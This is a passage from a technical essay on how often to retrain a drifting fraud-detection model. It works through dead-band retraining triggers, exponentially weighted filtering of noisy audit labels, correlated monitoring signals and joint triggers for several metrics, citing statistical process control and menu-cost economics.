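With a single parameter displaced by d, and loss converted into dollars, the excess loss is ad². A band that keeps the displacement below Λ therefore keeps the excess loss below aΛ². Putting in the fourth-root rule gives a trigger for the loss of

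√(6aCσ²).

For the fraud model, that is about $7,750 a week. This loss trigger describes the same policy as the 2.8-point displacement trigger, but the two scale differently with costs. If a release becomes 16 times cheaper, the displacement trigger should halve and the loss trigger should fall to a quarter of its value. A team that watches loss and only halves its trigger would let displacement grow 41% too large and pay 25% more than it needs to.

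The speed of drift is also harder to estimate from the loss. A typical week's drift of half a point adds only $250 to the weekly loss just after retraining, but at the edge of the band it raises or lowers the loss by about $2,800. A team that measured volatility in the first quiet weeks would be badly misled. The loss also doesn't show the direction of the error, which the team needs to know if errors in the two directions have different costs.

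A steady rise in loss can come from random drift as well as steady decay, because under random-walk drift without retraining, the expected excess loss rises by the same amount, aσ², every week. If the weekly loss reliably rises by g dollars each week, the best retraining interval is √(2C/g) weeks. When g is $250, this is 18 weeks, the same as the best calendar schedule for the running example.

With only one parameter, the actual loss varies widely around this average, which is why the calendar costs 73% more than the trigger. If many parameters drift independently, the randomness averages out. With ten equally important parameters, the calendar's extra cost in the model is about 10%. A calendar schedule would therefore be reasonable for a large AI model whose performance declines as smoothly as the Stack Exchange classifier's did.

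### Retraining that misses

So far we have assumed that every retraining hits the target exactly. According to Del Castillo and Göb, Jensen and Vardeman (1993) allowed for random errors in the adjustment itself and found that the best policy had a dead band even with no fixed cost.

The reason is easiest to see when the model has one week left to run. Suppose retraining leaves the model with a random deviation that has mean zero and standard deviation τ. Keeping the old model costs ad², and replacing it costs aτ² on average, apart from the coming week's drift, which is the same in both cases. The team should therefore retrain only if the deviation is greater than τ in size. Otherwise it would exchange a small known error for one that costs more on average, as Deming's demonstrator did with the funnel.

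When there is a fixed cost as well, the continuous model gives

Λ² = τ² + √(6Cσ²/a − 2τ⁴),

as long as τ is well inside the band. If τ is one point, the fraud model's trigger rises only from 2.8 to 2.9 points, though the total cost rises by 11%. With expensive releases, the fixed cost accounts for nearly all of the band. For a team that can release almost for free, τ sets the width.

Recent experiments suggest that τ can be small for one property of a model and large for another. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure. The share of puzzles solved varied from 0.34 to 0.49. The share of failures that the model admitted varied from 0.26 to 0.90, although the average admission rate had hardly changed from before this training. Even with the random seed and data order fixed,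 differences in hardware rounding moved the admission rate between 0.19 and 0.85.

Training rewarded correct answers and left admissions largely unconstrained, which seems to be the cause. A test of this explanation used a polite opening phrase. The phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 0.90 across runs when nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, but when a marker in the prompt did, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

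*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds a similar contrast in image recognition. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes cannot alter the model's answer. Its standard deviation across ten training seeds was 28.8%, whereas an earlier experiment on ImageNet photographs found 0.1% for ordinary accuracy.

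A fraud model's average predicted risk probably varies relatively little between training runs, because training fits it directly. But retraining to correct that average also randomly changes properties that training doesn't control. If one of those properties matters for safety, the team should include the possible change in the cost of acting.

Measuring τ takes some care. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) attributes at most 10% of the variation between training runs of software agents to the training seed. Most came from which data each run used and from variation that neither the seed nor the data explained. Drawing subsamples from a single batch of data, instead of collecting independent batches, halved the measured standard deviation on the hardest task and hid every catastrophic failure. A team that retrains five times on the same file with different seeds may therefore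 conclude that its process is much more consistent than it is.

### Late and partial repairs

Suppose eight weeks pass between the decision to retrain and the release, and that the new model corrects only the deviation that existed at the start. Under random-walk drift, the best trigger doesn't change. Drift during those eight weeks adds σ² × 8 to the expected squared deviation whatever the team decides, so the delay costs a flat $2,000 a week. But if the team reacts to the old model's deviation again in week three, while the first repair is still under way, it will pay for the same correction twice.

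With steady decay, the delay does change the timing. At 0.1 points a week, each new model is already 0.8 points off target when it arrives. The best interval falls from 18 weeks to 15, and the team should begin work at a deviation of 1.5 points instead of 1.8. Luceno also considers delayed action and observes that the tests needed to sample a process often cause the delay. For the fraud team, the equivalent delay is the wait for labels.

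Some repairs are incomplete because engineers limit the size of a change, or because they train on old and new data together and the model learns a compromise. For the machine tool, *Optimal constrained adjustments for quality control* (1997) finds that a cap on the size of an adjustment hardly affects the best limits unless the cap is severe. Likewise, if each retraining of the fraud model removes only half of the deviation, the best trigger is still 2.8 points, to one decimal place, but the team retrains every 24 weeks instead of 31 and pays 29% more. Only a very weak repair moves the trigger much. If each retraining removes a tenth of the deviation, the best trigger is 3.6 points.

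When several of these complications occur together, short formulas are not enough. *Choice of Repeated and Bounded Adjustment Schemes* (Luceno, Puig-Pey and Gonzalez, 1996) gives a numerical method and computer code for processes with steady drift, measurement errors and adjustment errors. The method finds the best limits together with the size of each adjustment and the time between measurements.

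### A model about to be replaced

Crowder showed in 1992 that the band widens towards the end of a production run, and the same reasoning applies to a model with a retirement date. With n weeks left and no further retraining, a correction now saves ad²n, so the team should make it only if the deviation d exceeds √(C/(an)), the same expression as for a sudden shift. For the fraud model, that threshold is 3.2 points with four weeks left, 4.5 with two and 6.3 with one. Much further from the end, the long-run band applies instead, because the expression ignores the option of retraining later and so gives too low a trigger.

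*When to retrain a machine learning model* proves a related limit without assuming random-walk drift. If newer training data can improve performance only at a bounded rate, the maximum cost at which retraining is worthwhile grows at most with the square of the time remaining. On one test dataset, the theorem ruled out retraining above a relative cost of 0.96, while a planner with perfect foresight stopped retraining at about 0.5.

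Both calculations assume that the end date is certain, but replacement projects slip, and a team that keeps expecting a new model in four weeks will always have a reason not to retrain the old one. If the fraud model sits three points off target while its successor is six months late, the delay costs $234,000, almost six times the price of the retraining the team skipped.

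## Noisy and correlated monitoring signals

The triggers so far apply to the true deviation, which the fraud team never sees. Suppose experts label 400 randomly chosen payments each week, and the team compares the fraudulent share with the model's average prediction. If about a fifth are fraudulent, each reading has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/400), or 2 percentage points. The true deviation typically moves only half a point in a week, so sampling error accounts for 97% of the variance in week-to-week changes in the readings.

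If the team retrained whenever a single reading was at least 2.8 points from the target, it would retrain in 16% of weeks even if the model were perfectly accurate. With the 2.5-point trigger for weekly checks, it would retrain in 21% of weeks. Real drift makes large readings more likely, so the team would retrain more than once every five weeks and spend over $8,400 a week on releases, three times the total cost of applying the same trigger to the true deviation.

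### Filtering the readings

A better estimate combines the latest reading with earlier ones. Let d be the true deviation, e the week's drift, u the measurement error and y the reading. Then

dₜ = dₜ₋₁ + eₜ and yₜ = dₜ + uₜ,

so the reading changes each week by

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = eₜ + uₜ − uₜ₋₁.

These changes have variance σ² + 2s². Two neighbouring changes share one measurement error with opposite signs, so their covariance is −s². Changes further apart are uncorrelated.

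Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, shows that a standard time-series model has the same pattern. Statisticians call it IMA(0,1,1), for integrated moving average, and write it as

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = εₜ − θεₜ₋₁,

where the shocks ε are independent with variance v. Matching the variance and covariance of the two versions gives

θv = s² and (1 − θ)²v = σ².

For the fraud model, θ is 0.78 and the shocks have a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

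The best forecast for this model is an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, which the team can update with one line of arithmetic:

new estimate = old estimate + (1 − θ) × (reading − old estimate).

The latest reading gets a weight of about 0.22, and each earlier reading counts 22% less than the one after it. A reading five points above the old estimate moves the estimate up by 1.1 points. This weight is within the usual range for industrial series, which Shi (2012) gives as 0.2 to 0.4 in *Feedforward Control and Process Improvement for Some Time Series Disturbance Models*.

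The filtered estimate has a standard error of 0.94 points, about the same as a single audit of 1,800 payments. If the model stayed exactly on target, the estimate would be off by more than 2.5 points in only one week in 2,600.

Ledolter and Box (1976), in *Conditions for the Optimality of Exponential Smoothing Forecast Procedures*, prove that this kind of smoothing gives the best forecasts only for a limited class of processes, which does not include steady decay. If the fraud model decayed by 0.1 points a week, the estimate would lag the true value by about 0.35 points. That lag is tolerable here, but it would grow in proportion to the rate of decay.

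### Why noise leaves the width unchanged

A team with noisy data needs a wider band if it acts on single readings, but not if it acts on the filtered estimate. Each week the estimate moves by (1 − θ)εₜ, and by the matching above the variance of that step is exactly σ². Since the shocks are independent, the estimate is a random walk with the same volatility as the true deviation.

This can also be explained without algebra. The estimate's error stays about the same size however long the team watches, so over hundreds of weeks the estimate must move as far as the true value does. Because the estimate's steps are independent, they must have the same variance as the true value's steps.

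The error is uncorrelated with the estimate, because the team could use any correlation to improve the estimate. The expected squared deviation is therefore the squared estimate plus the variance of the error, (1 − θ)s². The variance costs the fraud team $880 a week whatever trigger it picks. The rest of the problem is the one already solved, so the best trigger for weekly checks is still 2.5 points and the average interval 31 weeks. The total cost rises from $2,750 to about $3,630 a week.

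Del Castillo and Göb's cost function also has a noise term that doesn't depend on the band. This term is larger in a factory because the scatter is often in the product itself and wrong-sized parts do harm, while sampling error in an audit does harm only if someone acts on it.

This calculation assumes that retraining removes the estimated deviation but leaves the error in the estimate. A team that retrains on a very large set of fresh labels may do better. If each new model starts exactly on target, the first reading after a release should get a weight of only 0.06, because the team already knows the model's deviation more precisely than one audit can measure it. The weight then rises to nearly 0.22 over about eight weeks. Under this assumption, the policy costs roughly $3,310 a week.

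Audits are worthwhile only if they save more than their labels cost. Doubling them from 400 to 800 payments a week would save about $290 a week, so the extra labels are worth buying only at less than about 72 cents each. The best calendar schedule for retraining needs no audits and costs about $4,600 a week when each week's harm is counted at the end of that week. If every new model starts on target, auditing 400 payments a week saves about $1,290 a week compared with that schedule, or $3.20 a label. Where each label takes an hour of an expert's time, labeling would cost more than it saves, and the team would do better to retrain on the schedule.

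### Acting on the last reading

In 1981 the Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi recommended the simpler rule of acting when the latest reading passes a limit and basing the adjustment on that reading. When measurement is precise, θ is close to zero and this is the same as the EWMA rule. For the fraud team the two rules differ a great deal, and the harm from Taguchi's rule comes mostly from the size of the correction rather than its timing.

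The team can avoid most false triggers by widening the limit. If each new model starts on target, the best limit for single readings is about 5.3 points, and the policy costs roughly $3,750 a week. That is only 13% more than the filtered rule costs under the same assumption, and the team doesn't have to keep a running average.

Correcting by the full reading is much worse. A reading usually passes a wide limit because drift and measurement error happen to be in the same direction. With a limit of five points, the readings that pass it average 5.9 points, but the true deviation at those times averages only 2.1. If the team shifted every prediction by the whole reading, the model would end up almost four points off in the opposite direction, on average. The team can avoid this error by retraining on plenty of new labels instead of quickly recalibrating to last week's audit.

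The General Electric polymer plant had used a cautious rule of this kind, under which operators changed the catalyst by one gallon when a batch's viscosity fell outside the control limits. Vander Wiel and colleagues replaced it with a model that separated the wandering of the process from measurement noise. For one reactor, the standard deviation of the noise in the fitted model was 1.22 units, close to the 1.2 found in an independent study of the laboratory's measurement error. A team with weekly audits can make a similar check by comparing the noise in its fitted model with the standard error expected from the sample size. If the fitted noise is much larger, the cases are probably not independent.

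### When readings are correlated

Successive readings may be correlated for several reasons, and the filter handles only some of them well. If the cause is real drift that accumulates, the filter relies on the correlation, because it makes last month's readings informative about today.

Persistent measurement errors are more dangerous because averaging doesn't remove them. Suppose one expert labels all the payments and calls one percentage point too many of them fraudulent. The estimate will settle one point from the truth, and each retraining will put the model one point off target, at a cost of $1,000 a week. The chart will look normal. Now suppose the expert leaves and the replacement is three points stricter. The estimate will typically cross the trigger after about eight weeks, and the team will retrain a sound model into one that is three points off.

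Reusing one test set has a similar effect. The sampling error of 400 fixed cases is the same every week, so after 20 weeks the average reading is still uncertain by two points. The error cancels when the team compares one week with another, so a fixed set is useful for detecting that a supplier has changed the model. The team can't use it to detect changes in customers or thieves, because the cases are old.

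Measurement errors may also persist from week to week, for example when the same large merchants dominate the audit for months. If each week's error has a correlation of 0.8 with the next week's, the filtered estimate will be outside the 2.5-point band in 9% of weeks even if the model never drifts, compared with one week in 2,600 when errors are independent.

A team cannot tell a permanently biased grader from a permanently biased model using a single series of readings. It needs a second source, such as a new random sample each week or a second expert who labels some of the same payments without seeing the first expert's answers. Errors in different metrics can also be correlated, which matters when one retraining repairs several metrics.

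Clustering within one audit is easier to deal with. Suppose the 400 payments come from 40 merchants, ten from each, and outcomes at the same merchant have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the reading is 1.9 times what it would be for independent payments (1 + 9 × 0.1). The standard error is 2.8 points instead of 2, and if the team kept the old weight, the estimate would leave the band about one week in 100 even with no deviation. If the team draws different merchants every week, it only has to use the larger standard error when choosing the weight. If it returns to the same merchants, part of the error will persist from week to week.

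The filter shrinks fast cycles much more than slow ones, so a slow seasonal swing can look like drift. With a weight of 0.22, a yearly swing of three points appears in the estimate about three weeks late as a swing of 2.7 points, which is enough to cross the trigger. A monthly swing of the same size, perhaps from paydays, shrinks to less than 0.6 points. The team can subtract the usual seasonal pattern from the readings before filtering them, but it needs several years of records to know the pattern.

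### Charts designed for independent data

Correlation can greatly increase a control chart's false-alarm rate. With the clustered merchants above, three-standard-deviation limits that assume independent payments would give one false alarm in 34 samples instead of the usual one in 370.

Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart*, simulated this problem for a chart that monitors several measurements at once. The items within each sample were correlated, while successive samples were independent. A chart designed for independent data gave false alarms far more often as the correlation rose. Calculating the limits from the true variance restored the intended false-alarm rate, but correlated samples still contain less information. With 15 items in a sample and three measurements on each, the corrected chart took an average of 2.2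 samples to detect a shift of half a standard deviation when the data were independent, and 67.8 when the autocorrelation was 0.7.

Correlation may affect an EWMA chart less. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* finds that the chart's ability to detect shifts in the mean is quite robust to correlation. However, a chart can detect real shifts reliably and still raise too many false alarms.

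Popular drift detectors can raise false alarms even on independent data. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew a batch of records from one fixed dataset every day for 30 simulated days, so any alarm was false. Singh tested the Population Stability Index (PSI), which compares histograms of old and new data, at the standard industry threshold of 0.2. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 12 days with 150 records, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200.

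A rough calculation explains the worst result. If 50 records fall into ten equally likely bins, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18, and Singh's detector checked many features a day. The threshold was within the range of variation expected from chance, as a 2.8-point trigger would be for readings with a two-point standard error.

A detector can have few false alarms simply because it rarely goes off. In Singh's tests, maximum mean discrepancy had very few false alarms but detected almost none of the drift that Singh added. Singh also tested a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. In the detailed tables, each of the three detectors concerned has the same false alarm counts with and without the correction, yet Singh recommends it and reports that it cut false alarms substantially.

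### Tests that allow continuous checking

Repeated testing can cause false alarms even when each test is sound. A team that tests its model daily, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, will almost certainly have one within a year. Several recent methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes such a method, PITMonitor. For each new case, it records where the outcome fell within the model's predicted distribution and ranks that position among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. PITMonitor then updates a score that starts at 1 and tends to grow only if the ranks become predictable. Otherwise, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. An alarm at a score of 20 therefore has at most a 5%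 chance of ever being false, however often the team checks.

Farran compared it with seven common detectors on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. Its detection rates were competitive with those of the best detectors, but it took much longer to respond when the change affected only part of the input space.

The guarantee covers a model whose calibration is stable and whose cases are independent. Under random-walk drift, calibration starts to change in the first week, so an alarm is correct whenever it comes. The fraud team already knows its model drifts and wants to know whether the deviation is large enough to justify spending $40,000.

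Other tests come closer to answering that question. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a test for models that keep adapting after release. It needs no labels and raises an alarm only when performance has worsened by more than a set tolerance, which a team could take from the dead-band rule. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes a test that bounds false alarms under every process that a given model allows, so a team could include tolerable drift among those processes.

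Even then, a strict limit on false alarms is a poor fit for retraining, because waiting for stronger evidence can add several times more harm than the $40,000 cost of a needless retraining. Suppose the true deviation jumps to four points and stays there. A test designed for exactly that jump would need about 17 weekly audits before the evidence favored a four-point deviation over a 2.8-point one by 20 to one. By then the harm would be over $260,000. The filtered estimate would typically cross its trigger after four weeks, when the harm was $64,000.

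The stricter standard is easier to defend when an alarm does more than start a retraining. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), which also treats monitoring as a series of bets, gives stopping a production line and denying loans as examples. Alternatively, false alarms can be assigned a cost. *Economic statistical process control for over-adjusted process mean* (Yang and Yang, 2004) designs a control chart that accounts for the costs of both needless and missed adjustments, and caps the probability of each error. In its hypothetical example, the cheapest plan was to sample 25 items an hour and use the usual three-standard-deviation limits.

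### Late labels

If labels arrive six weeks late, the latest audit describes the model as it was six weeks ago. Pollock shows that the forecast is flat under random-walk drift, so the best estimate for today is the same as the estimate for six weeks ago, but with a larger error. The delay costs the fraud team $1,500 a week, which is as much as a six-week wait for a release would cost and more than the noise in the audits costs.

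As with a slow release, the best trigger stays the same, provided a new model can learn only from the weeks with labels. *Optimization of checking interval and adjustment limit for random-walking process* (Shirono, Tanaka and colleagues, 2013) finds that a longer delay narrows the best limit, but in that paper the adjustment removes all the deviation present when it takes place, including what built up during the delay. In the paper's example, lengthening the delay from one unit of production to 50 lowered the best limit from 2.98 to 2.85 micrometres and raised the cost by 6%. The model has no measurement noise.

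Labels that arrive at different speeds can also bias the signal. If the team counts every undisputed payment as legitimate, recent weeks will always seem to have less fraud than they did, because some cardholders haven't complained yet. This error recurs in every reading, so the filter can't remove it. The team could wait until most disputes are in, or divide recent fraud counts by the share of disputes that usually arrives by that age.

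At the polymer plant, the result for the latest batch was usually ready before the next batch started. Vander Wiel and colleagues called decisions made with that result one-step decisions, and those made with only the previous batch's result two-step decisions. A machine-learning team could make the same distinction each week, based on how old its latest labels were.

Work on systems with late labels has begun to draw on the theory of continuous checking. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) uses substitute signals to monitor risk decisions until the true outcomes arrive. It explains why ordinary confidence intervals are invalid when a team checks them repeatedly, but its evaluation uses simple thresholds.

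### When the team doesn't know σ or s

The team needs the drift volatility σ twice, for the trigger and for the filter. The filter is fairly forgiving. For a team that corrects every week with a weight G when the right weight is G₀, Shi gives the factor by which the variance of the forecast errors grows:

1 + (G − G₀)²/(G(2 − G)).

Using a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.22 would add 5%, or about $260 a week, for the fraud team. A weight of 0.1 would add 8%, and a weight of 1, which means trusting the last reading completely, would add 61%. Misjudging σ by a factor of two in either direction costs about $240 a week through its effect on the filter. In a dead band, too high a weight also makes the team retrain too early, because the estimate jumps around more.

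Estimating σ directly from the weekly changes in the readings is a much worse mistake. Those changes have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, almost six times the true volatility. A team that put this figure into the fourth-root rule would get a trigger of 6.7 points, which would almost triple the cost of drift and retraining in the continuous model.

In principle, the team can recover σ² by adding twice the covariance of neighbouring changes to the variance of the changes. For the fraud model, this gives 8.25 − 8 = 0.25. After a year of weekly audits, the sampling error in the variance alone is about 2, so the estimate could easily be negative. The team can improve it by calculating s from the sample size instead of estimating it, and by comparing readings that are far apart. For two readings 26 weeks apart, drift adds 6.5 to the variance of their difference, and noise adds 8.

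Engineers have also designed dead bands for processes whose parameters are unknown. *An EWMA-based Bounded Adjustment Scheme with Adaptive Noise Variance Estimation* (2002) handles noise whose size is unknown or changes during the run, and tests the method by simulation. *Adaptive deadband control of a drifting process with unknown parameters* (2007) takes a Bayesian approach, using sequential Monte Carlo. In outline, the method tracks many candidate values of the unknown parameters, each with its own estimate of the current deviation. After every reading, it gives more weight to the candidates that predicted the reading well. The decision to adjust then depends on all the candidates that remain plausible rather than on a single guess.

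For a fraud team with 52 readings a year, the starting candidates for σ would matter for a long time. The obvious source is the record of how quickly earlier versions of the model drifted. A team without that record could start with a wide range of values and narrow it as audits came in.

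## Several metrics repaired by one retraining

Most teams track more than one metric, and one retraining usually repairs several of them. Suppose the fraud model also scores payments in a second country, and the team measures how far its predictions deviate from the observed fraud rate in each country. The two deviations drift independently, each with the same volatility and harm per squared point as before. A retraining still costs $40,000 and returns both deviations to zero.

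The retraining trigger should depend on the two countries' deviations together, because one retraining would remove the whole off-target cost. Suppose each country instead had its own 2.8-point dead band, and the team retrained when either deviation left it. The team would retrain if one country was 2.8 points off and the other exactly on target, which costs about $7,800 a week, but would do nothing if both were 2.7 points off, which costs $14,600 a week.

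### A trigger for the total

Alvarez and Lippi (2014), in *Price Setting With Menu Cost for Multiproduct Firms*, solved this problem for a firm that sells n products and pays one fixed cost to change all its prices. Each price has a gap, which is the difference between the actual price and the most profitable one. The gaps follow independent random walks with equal volatility, and the lost profit grows with the sum of their squares.

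The best policy is to wait until that sum reaches a set level, then close every gap at once. With two products, the dead band is a circle around the target, and with three it is a ball. Alvarez and Lippi (2012), in *Price Setting with Menu Cost for Multi-Product Firms*, the working-paper version, derive the level as

√(2(n + 2)σ²C/a).

The working paper's introduction inverts the cost ratio, but the derivation gives the form used here. The formula is approximate for a firm that discounts future profits and becomes exact as the discount rate approaches zero.

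For a team that minimizes its average weekly cost, the derivation is short. Let y be the sum of the squared deviations and Y the level at which the team retrains. Each squared deviation rises by an average of σ² a week, so y rises by nσ², and the average adjustment interval is Y/(nσ²). The square of y rises at an average rate of 2(n + 2)σ²y. Over a cycle it goes from zero to Y², so the running total of y over a cycle averages Y²/(2(n + 2)σ²). Dividing this by the average interval gives the average value of y, and the cost per week is

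anY/(2(n + 2)) + Cnσ²/Y.

Minimizing this gives Alvarez and Lippi's level. With n = 1 it is the square of the trigger level in the fourth-root rule.

For two countries, the team should retrain when the squared deviations add up to 8.9. A deviation of 3.0 points in one country alone, or 2.1 points in both, would reach that threshold. The team would retrain every 18 weeks on average, and the policy would cost $4,470 a week. If the model served ten such countries, the threshold would be 15.5, the average interval 6.2 weeks and the cost $12,900 a week.

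With more countries, the team retrains more often but tolerates a larger deviation in any one of them. With ten, a single country would have to be 3.9 points off to cause a retraining by itself. The threshold is this high because the other countries will soon require a retraining anyway, which will correct this country's deviation at no extra cost.

When the ten-country team retrains, usually no single country is the cause. The typical deviation at that point is 1.2 points, and in about 85% of cases every country is still inside the 2.8-point band it would have had on its own. Alvarez and Lippi find the same pattern in prices. A firm with one product makes only large price changes, but with four or more products, small changes are the most common.

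### What separate bands cost

For the same off-target cost, the joint trigger needs about 3% fewer retrainings than separate bands when there are two countries and 6% fewer when there are ten. The best separate bands cost 1.4% more than the joint trigger with two countries and 3% more with ten. The difference is small because retraining slightly early does little harm. For example, when one country is 2.8 points off target and the other is on target, a retraining is worth about $39,400, only $600 less than it costs.

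Separate bands do much worse if the team divides the cost of a retraining among them. If it charges each of ten countries $4,000, the fourth-root rule gives each a trigger of 1.6 points. But the first country to cross its trigger causes a retraining that costs the full $40,000. The team would retrain every 2.4 weeks instead of every 6.2 and pay 52% more than with the joint trigger.

They can also give a minor metric too much influence. Suppose errors in the second of two countries cost only $250 per squared point per week, because it has fewer customers. The one-metric rule would set its trigger at 3.9 points. The best joint rule is to retrain when

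(d₁/2.9)² + (d₂/4.6)²

reaches 1, where d₁ and d₂ are the deviations in the larger and smaller countries. The smaller country can therefore drift to 4.6 points before it justifies a retraining on its own.

This boundary is an ellipse. *Asymptotic Optimal Tracking* (2016) revisits the general problem of following several moving targets when each correction has a fixed cost. It reports that earlier research on rebalancing hedging portfolios had found that acting at the surface of an ellipsoid, an ellipse in more dimensions, was asymptotically optimal.

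### Why many metrics lead to a schedule

When many countries drift independently, the randomness in the sum of squared deviations averages out, as it does with a model's parameters. Alvarez and Lippi show that as n grows, the sum's path from zero to the trigger approaches a straight line. The firm then changes its prices at almost equal intervals, as in an older economic model where firms follow a timetable.

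In the continuous model, the standard deviation of the interval between retrainings is √(2/(n + 2)) times its mean. That is 82% of the mean with one metric, 41% with ten and 14% with a hundred. A team monitoring a hundred independent metrics could therefore end up retraining at nearly the same times as it would on a fixed schedule.

The saving from a trigger follows directly. If the team retrains every T weeks, the squared deviations add up to nσ²T/2 on average, so the cost per week is anσ²T/2 + C/T. The best schedule brings this down to σ√(2anC). The best trigger costs nσ√(2aC/(n + 2)). Dividing the second by the first gives √(n/(n + 2)), so the trigger saves a fraction

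1 − √(n/(n + 2))

of the schedule's cost. This is 42% for one metric, 29% for two and 9% for ten.

The saving also shrinks in dollars, from $1,890 a week with one country to $1,230 with ten, while the number of countries to audit rises from one to ten. At 400 payments per country, the trigger is worth having only if a label costs less than 31 cents, even if the audits contain no error. If labels cost more, the team should retrain every 5.7 weeks and use a small audit to check that its estimate of σ is still about right.

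### Metrics that drift together

Metrics rarely drift independently. For example, a new type of card theft may spread through several countries at once. Del Castillo and Göb work out a policy for two correlated metrics that the operator checks at regular intervals. They divide each forecast deviation by the standard deviation of its change over one period, which puts both on the same scale. Call the results U₁ and U₂. The operator adjusts both metrics when |U₁| + |U₂| reaches Λ.

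On a graph of U₁ against U₂, this dead band is a square standing on one corner. This shape simplifies the calculation because the sum and difference of two equally volatile series are uncorrelated, even when the series are correlated. Del Castillo and Göb can therefore treat the sum and difference as independent random walks. They conjecture that a circle would need the fewest interventions for a given loss, but they found it harder to analyse. Alvarez and Lippi had already proved that the circle is best for independent metrics that have equal volatility and harm and are checked continuously.

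The best Λ depends on the correlation and on a relative cost, which is the fixed cost divided by the amount that one period's drift adds to the expected off-target cost per period. For the model with two similar countries, the relative cost is 40,000/500, or 80. These are some of Del Castillo and Göb's results:

| Relative cost | Correlation | Best Λ | Average adjustment interval (periods) | Relative loss per period |
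|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 6.91 | 17.5 | 8.66 |
| 80 | 0.9 | 7.52 | 19.9 | 7.64 |
| 100 | 0 | 7.35 | 19.6 | 9.74 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 7.31 | 19.9 | 9.71 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 7.47 | 20.5 | 9.45 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 8.02 | 22.2 | 8.59 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 13.67 | 61.9 | 31.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 15.36 | 71.6 | 27.89 |

If the two countries drift independently, the fraud team should retrain when the sizes of the deviations add up to 3.5 points (6.91 × 0.5). The 17.5-week interval is close to the 18 weeks that the circle gives with continuous checking.

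At a relative cost of 100, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lengthens the average interval from 19.6 periods to 22.2 and lowers the loss by 12%. The squared deviations rise at the same average rate, but their sum varies more. When one metric stays near its target, the other probably does too, and the team can put off retraining for longer. The sign of the correlation makes no difference, because errors in opposite directions do as much harm as errors in the same direction. In Del Castillo and Göb's worked example, a simulated machine that polishes silicon wafers, the correlation between removal rate and unevenness is −0.875.

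They also write that the problem splits into two one-metric problems when the metrics are unrelated. That is true only if the operator can adjust each metric alone and each adjustment has its own fixed cost. When a single fixed cost covers both adjustments, the metrics remain linked. At a relative cost of 100, the one-metric rule would give two equally important, unrelated metrics an interval of about 35 periods each, compared with 19.6 in the table.

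For more than two metrics, the usual approach is simulation. *Multivariate bounded process adjustment schemes* (2018) estimates the deviations with a Kalman filter, which extends the EWMA to several related series, and then simulates the process to find the best trigger for each of two dead-band shapes. Its answers agree with the exact theory for one metric and with Del Castillo and Göb's for two.

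### How much correlation restores

If all n metrics move identically, they act as one metric with n times the harm, and the trigger's saving returns to 42%. Partly correlated metrics are harder to analyze. Alvarez and Lippi (2014), in *Supplement to "Price Setting With Menu Cost for Multiproduct Firms"*, show that when every pair of gaps has the same correlation, the firm needs to track only the sum of the squared gaps and the sum of the gaps. It tolerates a larger sum of squares when most of the gaps have the same sign.

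The best boundary in the continuous model is again an ellipsoid, and we can use it to calculate the saving over the best calendar schedule. The schedule's cost doesn't depend on the correlation. The following figures come from the model, not from deployed systems.

| Number of metrics | Saving if independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 29% | 31% | 38% |
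| 10 | 9% | 17% | 34% |
| 50 | 2% | 12% | 33% |

When metrics are correlated, the saving no longer disappears as more are added, because the drift they share never averages out. In Alvarez and Lippi's simulations of how prices respond to a change in the money supply, a correlation of one-half brings a ten-product firm most of the way back to the behaviour of a one-product firm. At the same correlation, the saving from a trigger recovers only about a quarter of the way from 9% to 42%.

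The number of metrics on a dashboard is therefore a poor guide to whether a team needs a trigger. When fifty metrics mostly follow one underlying change, such as a shift in who uses the product, a trigger still saves about a third of the schedule's cost. A general-purpose model that slowly goes out of date in dozens of unrelated subjects is closer to the independent case, which may be one reason periodic retraining does well in some experiments. A team can tell which case it is in by checking whether its metrics rose and fell together between past retrainings.

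### Measuring the total and pricing the repair

Squaring turns measurement errors of either sign into apparent harm. With 400 labelled payments per country, each reading has a standard error of two points, which adds an average of four squared points to the sum. Across ten countries, noise therefore adds an average of 40, far above the trigger of 15.5. If the team used raw readings, it would retrain in about 95% of weeks even with a perfect model. It should use the filtered estimates instead, with the same trigger.

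A biased expert does more damage when several metrics depend on the same person's labels. A one-point bias in all ten countries produces a sum of squares of 10, nearly two-thirds of the trigger, even if the model is exactly on target. The countries will also appear to drift together whenever the expert's standards change.

Some of the cost of a retraining may grow with the number of metrics. A team trains the model and gets approval once, but it may have to collect labels and run tests in every country. *Economies of scope in price setting* (Stella, 2020) used a supermarket chain's weekly data to estimate the shared cost of changing prices and the cost for each product, and found that both were substantial. In the US data that Alvarez and Lippi compare with their model, firms with about two products changed prices 2.4 times a year and firms with about ten changed them 3.5 times. For ten products,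 the model predicts 3.1 changes a year if the cost of an adjustment grows in proportion to the number of products, and 6.9 if the cost stays the same.

Even if each country added another $40,000 to the cost of a retraining, the best interval would fall from 31 weeks with one country towards 18 weeks as countries were added. Alvarez and Lippi explain this result for prices. A firm with one product can adjust only when its price is badly wrong, but a firm with many products also pays to adjust prices that are nearly right. If it adjusted only as often as the one-product firm, its prices would be further off on average, so it adjusts more often.

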